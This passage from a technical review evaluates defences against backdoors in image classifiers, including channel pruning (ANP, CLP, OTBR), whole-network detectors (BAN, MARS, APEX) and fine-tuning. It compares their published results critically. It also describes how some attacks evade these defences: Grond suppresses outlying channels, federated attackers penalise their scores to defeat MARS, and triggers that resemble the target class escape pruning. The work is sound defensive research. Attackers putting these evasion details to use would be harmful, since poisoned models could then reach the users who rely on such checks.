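The method relies on a correlation observed in networks with BadNets and Blend backdoors. The channels of the last convolutional layer that changed most when the network unlearned noise also tended to change most when it unlearned poisoned images. A defender cannot measure the second change without the trigger.

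This measure of weight change is closer to ANP's sensitivity than to CLP's. In a single step of ordinary gradient descent, a channel's weights change in proportion to how sensitive the loss is to them. The change therefore depends on the layers after the channel, which CLP's bound does not account for.

Unlearning noise also seems to push the network towards backdoor behaviour. According to the extended version, *Fusing Pruned and Backdoored Models* (2024), the first few steps lower both accuracy and ASR. After more steps, accuracy stays low but ASR becomes high, as it does when the network unlearns clean images.

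Pruning these channels removes the backdoor but can badly damage the network, so OTBR adds a repair step. This step matches the pruned network's channels to similar channels in the original, then averages the two networks' weights. It finds the matches using optimal transport, a method for turning one distribution into another with the least total movement. The table shows what each step contributes on CIFAR-10, again as accuracy and ASR in percent. LF is an attack that adds a fixed pattern across the whole image.

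| Attack | Before | Pruning only | Pruning and simple averaging | Full OTBR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 91.32 / 95.03 | 84.98 / 1.56 | 91.30 / 81.13 | 90.11 / 1.08 |
| Blend | 93.47 / 99.92 | 69.08 / 4.71 | 92.06 / 16.76 | 92.01 / 1.64 |
| LF | 93.19 / 99.28 | 54.15 / 0.83 | 90.97 / 60.40 | 87.68 / 9.69 |
| SSBA | 92.88 / 97.86 | 40.58 / 0.02 | 89.84 / 40.57 | 85.27 / 9.54 |

Pruning alone lowered the SSBA network's accuracy by 52 points, so the channels that change most during unlearning include many that ordinary classification needs, at least for some attacks. Full OTBR works much better, but its success is weaker evidence of where the backdoor is, because the repair changes weights throughout much of the network.

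Lin and colleagues tested OTBR and CLP on the same 16 combinations of attack and dataset, using PreActResNet-18. They counted a defence as successful if ASR ended below 20 percent and accuracy fell by less than 10 percent. OTBR succeeded in all 16 and CLP in two. The table gives average accuracy and ASR.

| Dataset | Attacks | Before | CLP | OTBR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 7 | 92.31 / 97.15 | 90.11 / 75.02 | 88.62 / 5.82 |
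| CIFAR-100 | 4 | 66.39 / 95.25 | 55.48 / 90.69 | 64.06 / 3.42 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 5 | 56.31 / 99.21 | 56.19 / 80.82 | 53.83 / 0.82 |

These results differ greatly from those in the original CLP paper. Lin and colleagues used BackdoorBench's default settings and do not report trying other values of $u$, so a better threshold might have narrowed the gap. They probably knew the method well, since Jianze Li and Li Liu co-authored both papers.

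CLP's effectiveness also seems to depend on the architecture. On PreActResNet-18, CLP left the CIFAR-10 BadNets network with an ASR of 77.50 percent. In the extended version's results on a standard ResNet-18, CLP lowered ASR from 94.80 to 9.02 percent for BadNets and from 92.96 to 1.66 percent for the input-aware attack, and accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point in both cases. Part of the reason may be that PreActResNet-18 normalises the input to each convolution instead of its output, so CLP's way of merging a convolution with the normalisation after it does not suit every layer.

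## Using the two signals to detect a backdoored network

ANP and CLP can prune any network, backdoored or not. A detection method classifies the whole network as backdoored or clean, so a user can reject a backdoored network and leave a clean one unchanged. It does not have to identify the channels responsible, so the classification can be correct even when the channel ranking behind it is poor. BAN bases its classification on adversarial neuron perturbation, and MARS uses Lipschitz bounds.

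### Counting predictions under perturbation

Wu and Wang found that perturbing a backdoored network's channels makes it misclassify many clean images as the target class. Xu and colleagues turned this finding into a test called BAN. On CIFAR-10, BAN searches for a damaging perturbation in 30 steps with a budget of 0.3, using 500 clean images not used in training.

The simplest test would be to count how many of those images the perturbed network assigns to each class. But repeated searches gave varying results, which Xu and colleagues suspect was due to the random starting values. Depending on those values, the search could find the backdoor or a perturbation that spreads errors over many classes.

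To steady the verdict, BAN also learns a mask on the network's last features, the 8,192 numbers that ResNet-18 passes to its final layer in this setting. If $g(x)$ denotes these features and $h$ the final layer, the mask $\mathbf{m}$ minimises

$$\mathcal{L}\big(h(g(x)\odot\mathbf{m}),\,y\big)-\mathcal{L}\big(h(g(x)\odot(1-\mathbf{m})),\,y\big)+\lambda\,\lvert\mathbf{m}\rvert .$$

The first term favours keeping features that give the correct class $y$. The second favours leaving out features that lead to a wrong class, and the third penalises a large mask. BAN then perturbs the network and classifies the clean images using only the left-out features. These features carry less evidence for the true class, so even a weak push towards the target class can change the prediction.

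Without the penalty, the mask tends to keep everything. The final layer then receives only zeros, so it gives every image the same class, and a clean network would look backdoored. In one CIFAR-10 example, the mask's entries added up to 7,898 at $\lambda = 0.7$ and 597 at $\lambda = 0.8$. BAN uses 0.75, midway between these values, and Xu and colleagues do not report detection rates for any other $\lambda$.

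The mask does not always separate the backdoor from ordinary features. In a BadNets network, the left-out features classified clean images almost as well as the kept ones, with a loss of 0.26 compared with 0.21. BAN still detected all 20 BadNets networks with this architecture, so detection probably relied mostly on the perturbation.

In an input-aware network, the mask kept nearly everything, and the features it left out had a loss of 2.25. Guessing evenly among ten classes gives a loss of 2.30, so the high loss may only mean that those features contained little information. Xu and colleagues interpret it as a sign of strong backdoor features. They do not report detection rates for the mask alone, which would help separate its contribution from the perturbation's.

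BAN reports a backdoor if the predictions concentrate in one class, which it treats as the target. For all-to-all attacks, it examines the predictions for each class separately. In a test on small fully connected networks, the benign network assigned 419 of 5,000 clean images to the target class, and the backdoored one assigned 3,607. The published rule requires a "high" share but gives no numerical cutoff, and many networks would fall between these two results.

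### Detection rates and false alarms

Xu and colleagues trained 20 CIFAR-10 networks for each attack on each of three architectures: ResNet-18, VGG-16 and DenseNet-121. They compared BAN with methods designed to reconstruct the trigger. For each class, Neural Cleanse searches for a small patch that makes the network assign images to that class, and it flags the class if the patch is unusually small. BTI-DBF separates ordinary features from suspected backdoor features, then trains a generator to alter images so that mainly the suspected features change. Each row of the table covers 60 networks and shows how many each method flagged. Bpp is an attack that slightly reduces the number of colour levels in an image.

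| Attack | BAN | BTI-DBF, modified | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarms) | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| BadNets | 59 | 53 | 56 |
| Blend | 55 | 55 | 59 |
| WaNet | 59 | 48 | 34 |
| Input-aware | 59 | 54 | 0 |
| Bpp | 58 | 50 | 9 |

BAN correctly classified 97.22 percent of all 360 networks and BTI-DBF 86.39 percent, a gap of 10.83 points. Xu and colleagues report an average advantage of 9.99 points. That figure seems to cover only the 300 backdoored networks, of which BAN detected 96.67 percent and BTI-DBF 86.67 percent.

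For the comparison, Xu and colleagues improved BTI-DBF by adding BAN's mask penalty. On ResNet-18, the original BTI-DBF detected 51 of 100 backdoored networks, the improved version 96 and BAN 98. Most of BAN's lead over the original here could therefore come from the penalty rather than the perturbation. On the other two architectures, BAN detected 192 of 200 backdoored networks and the improved BTI-DBF 164, so the rest of BAN's design seems to matter more there.

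BAN also raised no false alarms on 20 clean networks trained on larger datasets, bringing the total to none in 80. This is encouraging, but a test with a false-alarm rate of 3.7 percent would still produce no false alarms in 80 clean networks about one time in twenty. At that rate, if one downloaded network in 100 had a backdoor, about four in five alarms would be false. The clean networks also came from the group that designed the test, and networks trained differently might react differently to the perturbation.

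BAN took 56 seconds on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 and was 1.37 times as fast as BTI-DBF. On ImageNet200, which has 200 classes of larger photographs, it took about 19 minutes and was 5.11 times as fast. BAN does not train a trigger generator, and unlike Neural Cleanse, it does not repeat its search for every class.

### Repairing the network without ranking its channels

After detecting a backdoor, BAN fine-tunes the network to classify clean images correctly both with and without the perturbation:

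$$\min_{\mathbf{w},\,\mathbf{b}}\;\big[L_{\text{clean}}+0.5\,L_{\text{pert}}\big].$$

ANP combines the same two kinds of loss but adjusts only a mask on each channel, whereas BAN adjusts all the weights. BAN makes 25 passes through 5 percent of the training data. The table shows clean accuracy and ASR in percent for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fine-tuning under perturbation |
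|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 93.37 / 99.41 | 92.93 / 87.81 | 92.06 / 1.97 |
| Blend | 94.60 / 100.00 | 93.07 / 99.99 | 92.72 / 4.10 |
| WaNet | 93.57 / 99.37 | 93.05 / 1.10 | 92.05 / 0.91 |
| Input-aware | 93.17 / 97.88 | 94.11 / 0.46 | 92.78 / 1.48 |
| Bpp | 94.29 / 99.93 | 93.85 / 4.46 | 92.54 / 2.58 |

The perturbation was decisive against BadNets and Blend. Ordinary fine-tuning had already removed most of the other three backdoors, and it left accuracy higher than repair under perturbation did. On Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet200, repair under perturbation lowered accuracy by 3.0 to 8.5 points, but ordinary fine-tuning lowered it by about as much or more.

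When Xu and colleagues ran ANP with its default settings, it left an ASR of 97.24 percent for Blend, compared with 1.04 percent for fine-tuning under perturbation. Yet BAN had correctly flagged 18 of 20 Blend networks with this architecture. ANP can remove the backdoor only if it gives low masks to the right channels, whereas BAN can detect it as long as the combined effect of all the channels pushes enough images towards one class.

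ANP also failed against Blend in Iwahana and colleagues' tests, which used a picture as the trigger. The choice of picture cannot be the whole explanation, because Xu and colleagues used random noise, with the same blending strength and poisoning rate as Wu and Wang, and ANP still failed. In *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, whose four authors all worked on BAN, ANP lowered the ASR of another Blend network to 0.33 percent, so results can vary greatly even within one research group.

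Perturbation can reveal a backdoor only if the backdoored network reacts differently from a clean one. The same paper describes Grond, an attack that suppresses channels with unusually high Lipschitz bounds during training. When the researchers added noise of up to 30 percent to the batch normalisation parameters, accuracy fell to 90.05 percent in a Grond network and 91.21 percent in a benign one. At 50 percent, the Grond network was more accurate. The paper does not report how BAN performs against Grond, but five other detectors each flagged at most 5 of 20 Grond networks at any poisoning rate tested.

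### Comparing the models that participants send

It is hard to tell from Lipschitz bounds whether a network is backdoored, because clean networks also have channels with high bounds. In a benign VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, Tajalli and colleagues measured a largest bound of 7.75, higher than in most of their backdoored ResNet-18 networks on the same dataset. On CIFAR-100, a ResNet-18 with a BadNets backdoor had a largest bound of 4.64, below the benign ResNet-18's 4.92, so no single cutoff would separate these backdoored networks from the benign ones.

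In federated learning, participants train copies of a shared network on their own data and send the trained models to a server, which averages them into the next shared version. A malicious participant can send a backdoored model. The server has no access to the training data, but it receives many models with the same architecture and starting point, so it can compare them.

*MARS* starts from TAC, which it calls "backdoor energy". Computing TAC requires the trigger, which the server does not have, so MARS uses each channel's Lipschitz constant instead, much as CLP does. It then combines the highest 5 percent of scores in each layer into one list per model.

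MARS then divides the models into two groups according to the Wasserstein distance between their lists. For two lists of equal length, this distance is the average absolute difference between matching entries after both lists are sorted. Suppose two backdoored models have the scores $(1,2,3,4,5)$ and $(5,5,3,2,2)$, and a clean model has $(1,1,1,1,1)$. The distance between the backdoored models is 0.4, while their distances from the clean model are 2.0 and 2.4. Euclidean distance compares the entries in their original order, so it puts the first backdoored model closer to the clean model than to the other backdoored model.

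Sorting the scores discards which channel each one came from. MARS therefore does not require the backdoor to be in the same channels in every model, and it does not locate the backdoor. Against one attack, MARS with Euclidean distance detected only 35 percent of the backdoored models and rejected 51 percent of the benign ones. With Wasserstein distance, it detected all the backdoored models and rejected no benign ones.

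If the distance between the two groups' average lists is at most 0.03, the server treats every participant as honest and keeps both groups. Otherwise, it keeps only the group whose average list has the smaller norm.

### What comparison adds

The main experiments had 100 participants, including 20 attackers. Each round used 20 participants, four of them attackers. In model replacement, attackers enlarge their changes to dominate the average. In CerP, they keep their models close to honest ones and adjust the trigger to fit. In 3DFed, they use noise and decoy models to avoid detection. The table gives accuracy and ASR in percent for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

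| Attack | Plain averaging | CLP applied to every model | MARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model replacement | 78.32 / 99.68 | 75.01 / 10.88 | 85.16 / 9.40 |
| CerP | 84.49 / 93.70 | 78.52 / 11.00 | 85.37 / 10.03 |
| 3DFed | 84.37 / 96.76 | 69.25 / 7.55 | 85.07 / 9.86 |

These ASR figures include images that already belong to the target class, so even a clean network would score about 10 percent. MARS detected every backdoored model in these three tests and rejected no benign ones. Across MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, its only errors came under the 3DFed attack on MNIST, where it rejected 3.62 percent of the benign models.

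*MARS* calls CLP's pruning "inherently imprecise" and uses the scores only to compare models. CLP did remove too much in these tests. Accuracy was between 6.9 and 15.8 points lower with CLP than with MARS, although ASR fell about as far. The comparison puts CLP at a disadvantage, since CLP pruned the honest models in every round while MARS left them untouched.

The paper also says that its upper bound on backdoor energy gives MARS a mathematical guarantee that CLP lacks. But in MARS, as in CLP, a high score doesn't prove that a channel responds to the trigger, and both methods approximate the norm of each convolution in the same way.

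The experiments with different settings are better evidence that the scores contain a useful signal. Under 3DFed, MARS made no errors when it used the top 10 percent of scores or fewer, but it caught only 77 percent of the backdoored models when it used all of them. Backdoored and honest models therefore seem to differ mainly in their highest scores, as CLP assumes.

The cutoff for treating every model as honest also had a wide safe range. A cutoff of 0.03 was enough to avoid rejecting honest models when there were no attackers, and MARS still caught every 3DFed attacker at a cutoff of 1. MARS is therefore much less sensitive to its cutoff than CLP is to its pruning threshold for some attacks.

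However, a high score need not mean a backdoor. MARS also detected all the models from an attack meant only to lower the shared network's accuracy, and 80 percent of those from participants who had trained on wrong labels. Neither attack involves a trigger. The paper presents this as an additional use for the method, and it does help a server that wants to exclude any harmful model. But it also suggests that MARS detects unusual training in general, which weakens the evidence that the score measures backdoor behaviour.

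Attackers can also reverse the difference by adding a penalty on the scores while training their backdoored models. In the researchers' tests, a strong enough penalty made the backdoored models score lower than the honest ones. MARS then kept the attackers' group and rejected nearly all the honest models, which left the shared network with 10 percent accuracy and an ASR of 100 percent.

The two groups were still distinct, so keeping the larger group restored the defence, but this rule assumes that most participants are honest. The original rule assumes instead that attackers do not suppress their scores, and when they did not, it worked even with 95 percent of participants attacking. Attackers who formed a majority and suppressed their scores would defeat both rules, though the paper does not test this combination.

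### Random noise on the activations

*APEX* (Ren, Luo and Li, 2026) perturbs the outputs of a network's activation functions and leaves its weights and inputs unchanged. It adds random noise of size $\sigma$ after every activation, runs each image through the network 1,000 times in most experiments, and records how often the network predicts each class. Unlike BAN, it does not search for the most damaging perturbation.

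For a plain ReLU network, they prove that the class scores have the form

$$s(x) = \sigma\,U v + e(x).$$

Here $U$ contains the final layer's weights, and $v$ depends on the noise and the earlier weights but not on the image $x$. The remainder $e(x)$ stays bounded as $\sigma$ grows. With enough noise, the image therefore hardly affects the prediction, and the distribution of predictions depends mainly on the network.

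Ren and colleagues tested five attacks, including BadNets, Blend and the input-aware attack, on three combinations of architecture and dataset. Under large noise, the backdoored networks predicted the target class in the vast majority of runs, while benign networks spread their predictions over several classes. Random noise on the input also made predictions independent of the image, but did not concentrate them on the target class.

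The proof suggests connections to both signals. The vector $v$ depends on the weights but not on the biases, because large noise makes the biases negligible. A backdoor channel that a negative bias normally keeps inactive could therefore become active, as in Wu and Wang's explanation. Channels with larger weights also amplify the noise more, which fits the link between weight size and the Lipschitz bound. Ren and colleagues did not examine individual channels, so they did not test either connection.

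They also report how concentrated the predictions are but give no detection rates or cutoff, so their results cannot be compared directly with BAN's. The concentration was weaker in shallow convolutional networks. In backdoored DeiT networks, which are transformers, predictions first gathered in the target class as the noise increased, then partly spread out again. A detector based on this effect would need a noise level chosen for each architecture.

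## Which attacks the two signals catch and which they miss

Wu and Wang tested ANP, and Zheng and colleagues tested CLP, on attacks published by 2021. Some later attacks are designed to hide the trigger from people, or to make the network treat triggered images much like ordinary ones. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* compares the two pruning methods on twelve attacks, old and new. Pruning removed most of the backdoors, but two survived both methods.

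### Twelve attacks on ResNet-18

The researchers planted each backdoor in a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, with 5 percent of the training images poisoned by default. They gave ANP 500 clean images and CLP none, and used the default settings for both. Five of the attacks are the ones that recur throughout the pruning literature: BadNets, Blend, WaNet, the input-aware attack and the clean-label attack. The other seven differ in what they use as a trigger or in how they plant the backdoor:

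- Bpp reduces the number of colour levels in the image, which is very hard to see.
- AdvDoor uses an adversarial perturbation, a faint pattern that pushes even a clean network towards the target class.
- Narcissus is a clean-label attack whose trigger imitates features of the target class.
- Adap-Blend is a version of Blend that weakens the link between the trigger and the target class, so that the network's features for triggered and ordinary images overlap.
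- SSDT affects only images from a chosen source class and varies the trigger from image to image.
- DFST changes the image's style.
- DFBA needs no training data. It edits the weights of a finished network so that a single channel in each layer carries the backdoor.

The table shows clean accuracy and ASR in percent.

| Attack | Before | After ANP | After CLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 93.13 / 100 | 91.60 / 1.06 | 88.99 / 49.02 |
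| Blend | 94.42 / 100 | 93.57 / 0.33 | 90.30 / 0.54 |
| WaNet | 93.60 / 99.37 | 91.08 / 0.49 | 91.53 / 2.12 |
| Input-aware | 92.88 / 97.10 | 92.84 / 0.71 | 92.24 / 0.74 |
| Bpp | 94.19 / 99.93 | 92.96 / 2.97 | 93.37 / 1.89 |
| SSDT | 93.70 / 90.30 | 93.88 / 0.60 | 93.66 / 1.20 |
| DFST | 95.23 / 100 | 94.64 / 3.72 | 92.43 / 3.53 |
| DFBA | 88.99 / 100 | 88.96 / 9.55 | 88.96 / 9.57 |
| Clean-label | 94.31 / 100 | 91.02 / 24.43 | 90.96 / 0.38 |
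| AdvDoor | 93.97 / 100 | 91.46 / 28.83 | 89.22 / 6.13 |
| Narcissus | 93.58 / 99.64 | 89.76 / 49.18 | 93.19 / 97.82 |
| Adap-Blend | 92.74 / 99.67 | 86.48 / 67.73 | 92.49 / 99.62 |

ANP reduced ASR to below 10 percent for eight attacks, and CLP did so for nine. Only Narcissus and Adap-Blend stayed above 10 percent after both. The researchers use a more lenient standard, under which an attack survives only if its ASR is at least 60 percent. By that standard, CLP counts as having defended the BadNets network, although the network still classified nearly half of the triggered images as the target class.

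ANP almost eliminated BadNets but left the success rates of AdvDoor and the clean-label attack above 24 percent, while CLP did the reverse. These results fit with the two methods measuring different things, and they suggest that a defender might gain from using both.

No single entry in the comparison is strong evidence, because it gives one result per attack and no spread between training runs. For BadNets after CLP, the comparison lists an ASR of 49.02 percent, but Zheng and colleagues measured 6.42 percent at the same poisoning rate. For DFST, the comparison's ASR is lower than the roughly 60 percent that Li, Jiang and Yi found after CLP. The failures on Narcissus and Adap-Blend are too large to dismiss on these grounds, but each also comes from only one network.

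The changes in clean accuracy suggest how each method failed on those two attacks. CLP lowered accuracy by only 0.39 points on Narcissus and 0.25 points on Adap-Blend, and hardly changed ASR. It must have removed very few channels, or channels that did little for either task. ANP lowered accuracy more on these two networks than on any others (3.82 and 6.26 points), yet the Adap-Blend trigger still worked on two thirds of the images. In that network, ANP seems to have removed useful channels and kept some that the backdoor relied on.

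RNP, which also learns a mask, reduced the ASR of Adap-Blend to 1.56 percent, but accuracy fell by 14 points, to 78.63 percent. Against Narcissus, RNP left an ASR of 94.59 percent.

### CLP on road signs and larger photographs

The researchers also ran CLP, but not ANP, on two other datasets. For GTSRB, which contains 43 kinds of German road sign, they used ResNet-18 again. For ImageNet200, they used InceptionNeXt-Small, a newer convolutional network with large filters. The table shows accuracy and ASR in percent.

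| Attack | GTSRB before | GTSRB after CLP | ImageNet200 before | ImageNet200 after CLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 97.19 / 100 | 96.38 / 0.47 | 80.65 / 91.03 | 70.74 / 64.86 |
| Blend | 95.92 / 100 | 93.21 / 0.00 | 80.70 / 95.63 | 80.02 / 23.38 |
| WaNet | 98.69 / 99.77 | 90.14 / 18.14 | 81.24 / 99.97 | 77.18 / 99.78 |
| Input-aware | 99.08 / 99.65 | 98.08 / 14.63 | 79.74 / 99.98 | 76.97 / 84.49 |
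| AdvDoor | 95.80 / 99.99 | 90.09 / 66.39 | 80.72 / 100 | 77.90 / 100 |
| Bpp | 98.69 / 99.93 | 97.16 / 2.29 | 81.36 / 92.74 | 80.10 / 2.34 |
| Narcissus | 95.60 / 97.18 | 93.99 / 97.60 | 81.73 / 81.28 | 80.99 / 86.37 |
| SSDT | 96.02 / 77.78 | 94.65 / 19.31 | 75.45 / 100 | 76.02 / 94.00 |

On road signs, CLP removed BadNets almost completely, so its poor result on CIFAR-10 was not due to an inherent weakness against small patches. CLP did worse against AdvDoor on road signs, where the attack success rate was 66.39 percent, compared with 6.13 percent on CIFAR-10. It failed to remove Narcissus on any of the three datasets.

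On ImageNet200, CLP stopped only Bpp. It failed to stop WaNet, although it had cut that attack's ASR to 2.12 percent on CIFAR-10. It also lowered the accuracy of the BadNets network by almost ten points without disabling the backdoor.

Because the dataset and the architecture changed together, the table doesn't show which was responsible. The number of classes is an unlikely cause, because Zheng and colleagues used a ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet, which also has 200 classes, and reduced WaNet's ASR to 1.57 percent. The architecture seems a more likely cause, since CLP also did much worse on PreActResNet-18 than on the standard ResNet-18 in Lin and colleagues' tests. The pruning threshold may have contributed too, because Zheng and colleagues used a higher one for Tiny ImageNet than for CIFAR-10.

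### Why a faint trigger can be easier to catch

WaNet and Bpp alter the image so little that a person would probably overlook their triggers, yet both pruning methods stopped these attacks on CIFAR-10. The researchers suspect that a small change in the image must produce a prominent change inside the network to override the evidence for the true class.

The earlier inequality between TAC and the Lipschitz constant makes part of this argument exact. Rearranged, it gives a lower limit on the constant $L_k$ of channel $k$:

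$$L_k \;\geq\; \frac{\mathrm{TAC}_k}{\text{average of } \lVert x-\delta(x)\rVert_2}.$$

If a trigger changes the image only slightly but changes the channel's output a lot, the channel must have a large Lipschitz constant. Tajalli and colleagues measured both changes in ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives the largest TAC in the last convolutional layer divided by the average change in the image. The ASR figures come from the twelve-attack comparison, which used different networks.

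| Attack | Change in image | Largest TAC | Smallest possible $L_k$ | ASR after ANP / CLP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFBA | 2.99 | 413 | 138 | 9.55 / 9.57 |
| Bpp | 0.525 | 8.50 | 16.2 | 2.97 / 1.89 |
| WaNet | 1.42 | 10.7 | 7.5 | 0.49 / 2.12 |
| BadNets | 2.84 | 3.90 | 1.4 | 1.06 / 49.02 |
| Adap-Blend | 4.97 | 4.58 | 0.9 | 67.73 / 99.62 |
| Blend | 4.92 | 3.05 | 0.6 | 0.33 / 0.54 |
| Narcissus | 9.98 | 6.23 | 0.6 | 49.18 / 97.82 |
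| DFST | 10.8 | 6.41 | 0.6 | 3.72 / 3.53 |

The Adap-Blend row uses a network with 0.3 percent poisoning, where the attack reached an ASR of 87.9 percent. At 5 percent poisoning, it reached only 53.9 percent in these measurements, compared with 99.67 percent in the twelve-attack comparison. Attacks of this kind can be unreliable even without a defense, and a backdoor that the network has only partly learned will leave weaker traces.

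Both methods stopped every attack that needed strong amplification, but results varied for attacks that needed little. A trigger that changes the image heavily can work through channels of modest sensitivity. This is true of Narcissus, which changes the image 19 times as much as Bpp, and of Blend and DFST. Both methods still removed Blend and DFST, evidently because the network had formed channels that pruning could find.

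Strong amplification does not guarantee an outlying channel either. The ratio measures amplification from the image to the last convolutional layer, whereas CLP compares channels within one layer. ResNet-18 has 17 convolutions along its main path, and if each enlarged the difference by 18 percent, the total would be about 16.7, enough for Bpp. The network instead has channels that CLP can detect, which must be a result of how training distributes the amplification.

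Tajalli and colleagues found the same trade-off, though a weak one, across their 76 networks. Within each dataset, measures of how much the trigger alters the image had an average rank correlation of −0.28 with measures of how strongly it shows up in individual channels. Triggers that are harder for people to see therefore tend, if anything, to stand out more inside the network.

### What the escaping attacks have in common

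Narcissus and AdvDoor both use triggers that resemble evidence for the target class. A clean network already has channels that respond to such evidence, since it uses them to recognise ordinary pictures of that class. These attacks can exploit those channels, so they rely less on creating new ones that respond only to the trigger.

This would make the backdoor harder to find with either signal. ANP tends to keep a channel that helps recognise birds, because the network needs it to classify clean images. CLP is unlikely to flag a channel that already responds well to the trigger, because its weights need not grow.

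Measurements of the trigger's effect are consistent with this explanation. On CIFAR-10, Tajalli and colleagues' score, which combines TAC and the Lipschitz bound, averaged 21.0 for Bpp, 16.2 for BadNets and 9.30 for WaNet, but only 2.15 for Narcissus. A low score can mean that the trigger affects the backdoored network little more than it would affect a clean one. But Blend and DFST also scored below 4, so a low score does not predict that a backdoor will survive pruning.

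The twelve-attack comparison tested for the same difference with BAN's feature mask. For WaNet, the input-aware attack and Bpp, the loss was far higher on the features the mask left out. The difference was less prominent for AdvDoor, Narcissus and Adap-Blend. The comparison concludes that attacks with prominent backdoor features are easier to defend against.

This measure is also an imperfect guide. BAN's mask barely separated the features of a BadNets network, but ANP usually removes BadNets backdoors easily.

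Adap-Blend escapes for a different reason, since its trigger, like Blend's, is an unrelated picture blended into the image. The attack is designed to make the network's features for triggered images overlap with those for clean ones. This may also prevent the network from relying on a few strong channels, although the comparison does not test this separately.

An experiment in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* suggests that a trigger can escape CLP without resembling the target class. The experiment used a small picture of a car as the trigger and covered four versions of the attack, with "automobile" or "airplane" as the target class and with or without changed labels. The table gives ASR in percent.

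| Target class | Labels changed? | Before | After CLP | After FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automobile | No | 74.64 | 70.66 | 9.38 |
| Airplane | No | 94.42 | 93.50 | 31.37 |
| Automobile | Yes | 100 | 100 | 12.17 |
| Airplane | Yes | 100 | 100 | 7.39 |

CLP barely affected any of the four backdoors, including the two that made the network treat cars as evidence for "airplane". This may be because the network already recognises the trigger for some ordinary purpose, whichever class that purpose serves. The backdoor would then only require a change in how later layers use the car channels.

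The trigger's size is another possible explanation. The car covered 8 by 8 pixels, about seven times the area of the 3 by 3 BadNets patch, and a larger trigger needs less amplification. Testing a patch of random noise of the same size would help separate the two explanations, but the researchers do not report doing so.

### Missing channels or a failed ranking

Pruning may leave a backdoor intact because no small set of channels carries it, or because such a set exists but the method ranks its channels too low to remove them. A better signal would solve only the second problem.

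To distinguish between them, the researchers pruned with knowledge of the true trigger. They computed TAC for the channels of each backdoored network, zeroed the weights of every channel with a TAC above a cutoff, and measured accuracy and ASR at a range of cutoffs. The test covered ten of the twelve attacks (BadNets, Blend, WaNet, the input-aware attack, AdvDoor, Bpp, the clean-label attack, Narcissus, SSDT and Adap-Blend) and left out DFST and DFBA.

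For all ten attacks, at least one cutoff combined high clean accuracy with low ASR. The researchers show these results only as curves, so the exact loss in accuracy is unclear. The ten include Narcissus and Adap-Blend, the two attacks that survived both pruning methods. The networks backdoored by these two attacks therefore contained channels whose removal disabled the backdoor with little loss in accuracy, but neither signal identified enough of them.

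The remaining accuracy is more informative than the fall in ASR. Removing enough of the channels that respond to a trigger should stop almost any trigger from influencing the output, but the remaining accuracy means that the network could recognise ordinary images without those channels. The researchers used the ASR to choose each cutoff, which no real defender can do, although *TARE* points out that BackdoorBench chooses ANP's pruning threshold similarly.

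Average accuracy could also hide a drop in accuracy on the target class, which was "bird" for Narcissus. A loss of 30 points on birds alone would lower the average by only 3 points. In that case, the pruned channels might be ones that the network uses to recognize birds in general and that the trigger also exploits.

With these reservations, the test suggests that backdoor channels exist but are ranked poorly. The ANP results also support this explanation. On the Adap-Blend network, ANP lowered accuracy by more than six points and still left most of the backdoor, while pruning by TAC could remove the backdoor and keep accuracy high. Iwahana and colleagues' finding that pruning methods often choose channels that match TAC poorly is further support.

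CLP's failures may come from its cutoff as well as its ranking. At the usual threshold, it removes fewer than a tenth of the channels in any layer, and the backdoor channels could have had bounds just below the cutoff. The comparison does not report results at other thresholds for Narcissus or Adap-Blend, or where the channels with the highest TAC ranked under CLP.

Tajalli and colleagues' measurements suggest that ranking channels by their bound is at least part of the problem. In their CIFAR-10 networks, the largest bound was 7.37 for Narcissus, higher than for Blend (6.49), WaNet (6.33) or DFST (6.16). Yet in the twelve-attack comparison, CLP removed the other three backdoors and missed Narcissus. If the two sets of networks are similar, the Narcissus network had a channel with a high bound, but removing it would not have disabled the backdoor. The clean network's largest bound was 6.09,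 not far below those of the backdoored networks.

In VGG-16, the largest bound was 13.5 for Narcissus and 7.75 for a clean network, a much wider gap than in ResNet-18. On CIFAR-100, the two VGG-16 bounds were nearly equal, at 4.74 and 4.63. Whether an attack escapes CLP therefore probably depends on the architecture and dataset as well as the trigger.

Tajalli and colleagues also compared several measures with the outcomes of ten defences on two datasets, adjusting for the dataset and the attack success rate before the defence. The outcomes of pruning and repair methods were most closely associated with measures taken from individual channels, as one would expect if those measures capture something the methods use. But no measure predicted the outcome of every defence.

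Grond was designed to leave no outlying channels. Its ASR stayed at 84 percent or more after either ANP or CLP at every poisoning rate tested, and pruning by TAC lowered clean accuracy. Even a defender who knew the trigger could not cleanly separate the channels that carry the backdoor from those that ordinary classification needs, so the ranking is not the main problem here. A network can therefore have a working backdoor without backdoor channels in the strict sense, although the ten other attacks seem to produce them.

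In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) prove that some backdoors are almost impossible to detect, even by inspecting every weight. Their proof applies to networks that take discrete inputs, whose first layer is a fixed random Gaussian matrix that greatly compresses those inputs, and whose later layers neither stretch nor shrink differences too much. Showing that only the attacker can exploit the backdoor also requires standard cryptographic assumptions.

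### How fine-tuning compares

The same comparison includes five defences that retrain the network's weights. The average CIFAR-10 results over the twelve existing attacks, shown in the table, do not support the researchers' broad claim that these defences are generally more effective than pruning.

| Defence | Type | Average ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| FT-SAM | Fine-tuning | 5.40 |
| ANP | Pruning | 15.80 |
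| RNP | Pruning | 22.70 |
| CLP | Pruning | 22.71 |
| I-BAU | Fine-tuning | 28.43 |
| FST | Fine-tuning | 30.75 |
| BTI-DBF(U) | Fine-tuning | 37.97 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Fine-tuning | 42.65 |
| Fine-Pruning | Pruning, then fine-tuning | 56.28 |

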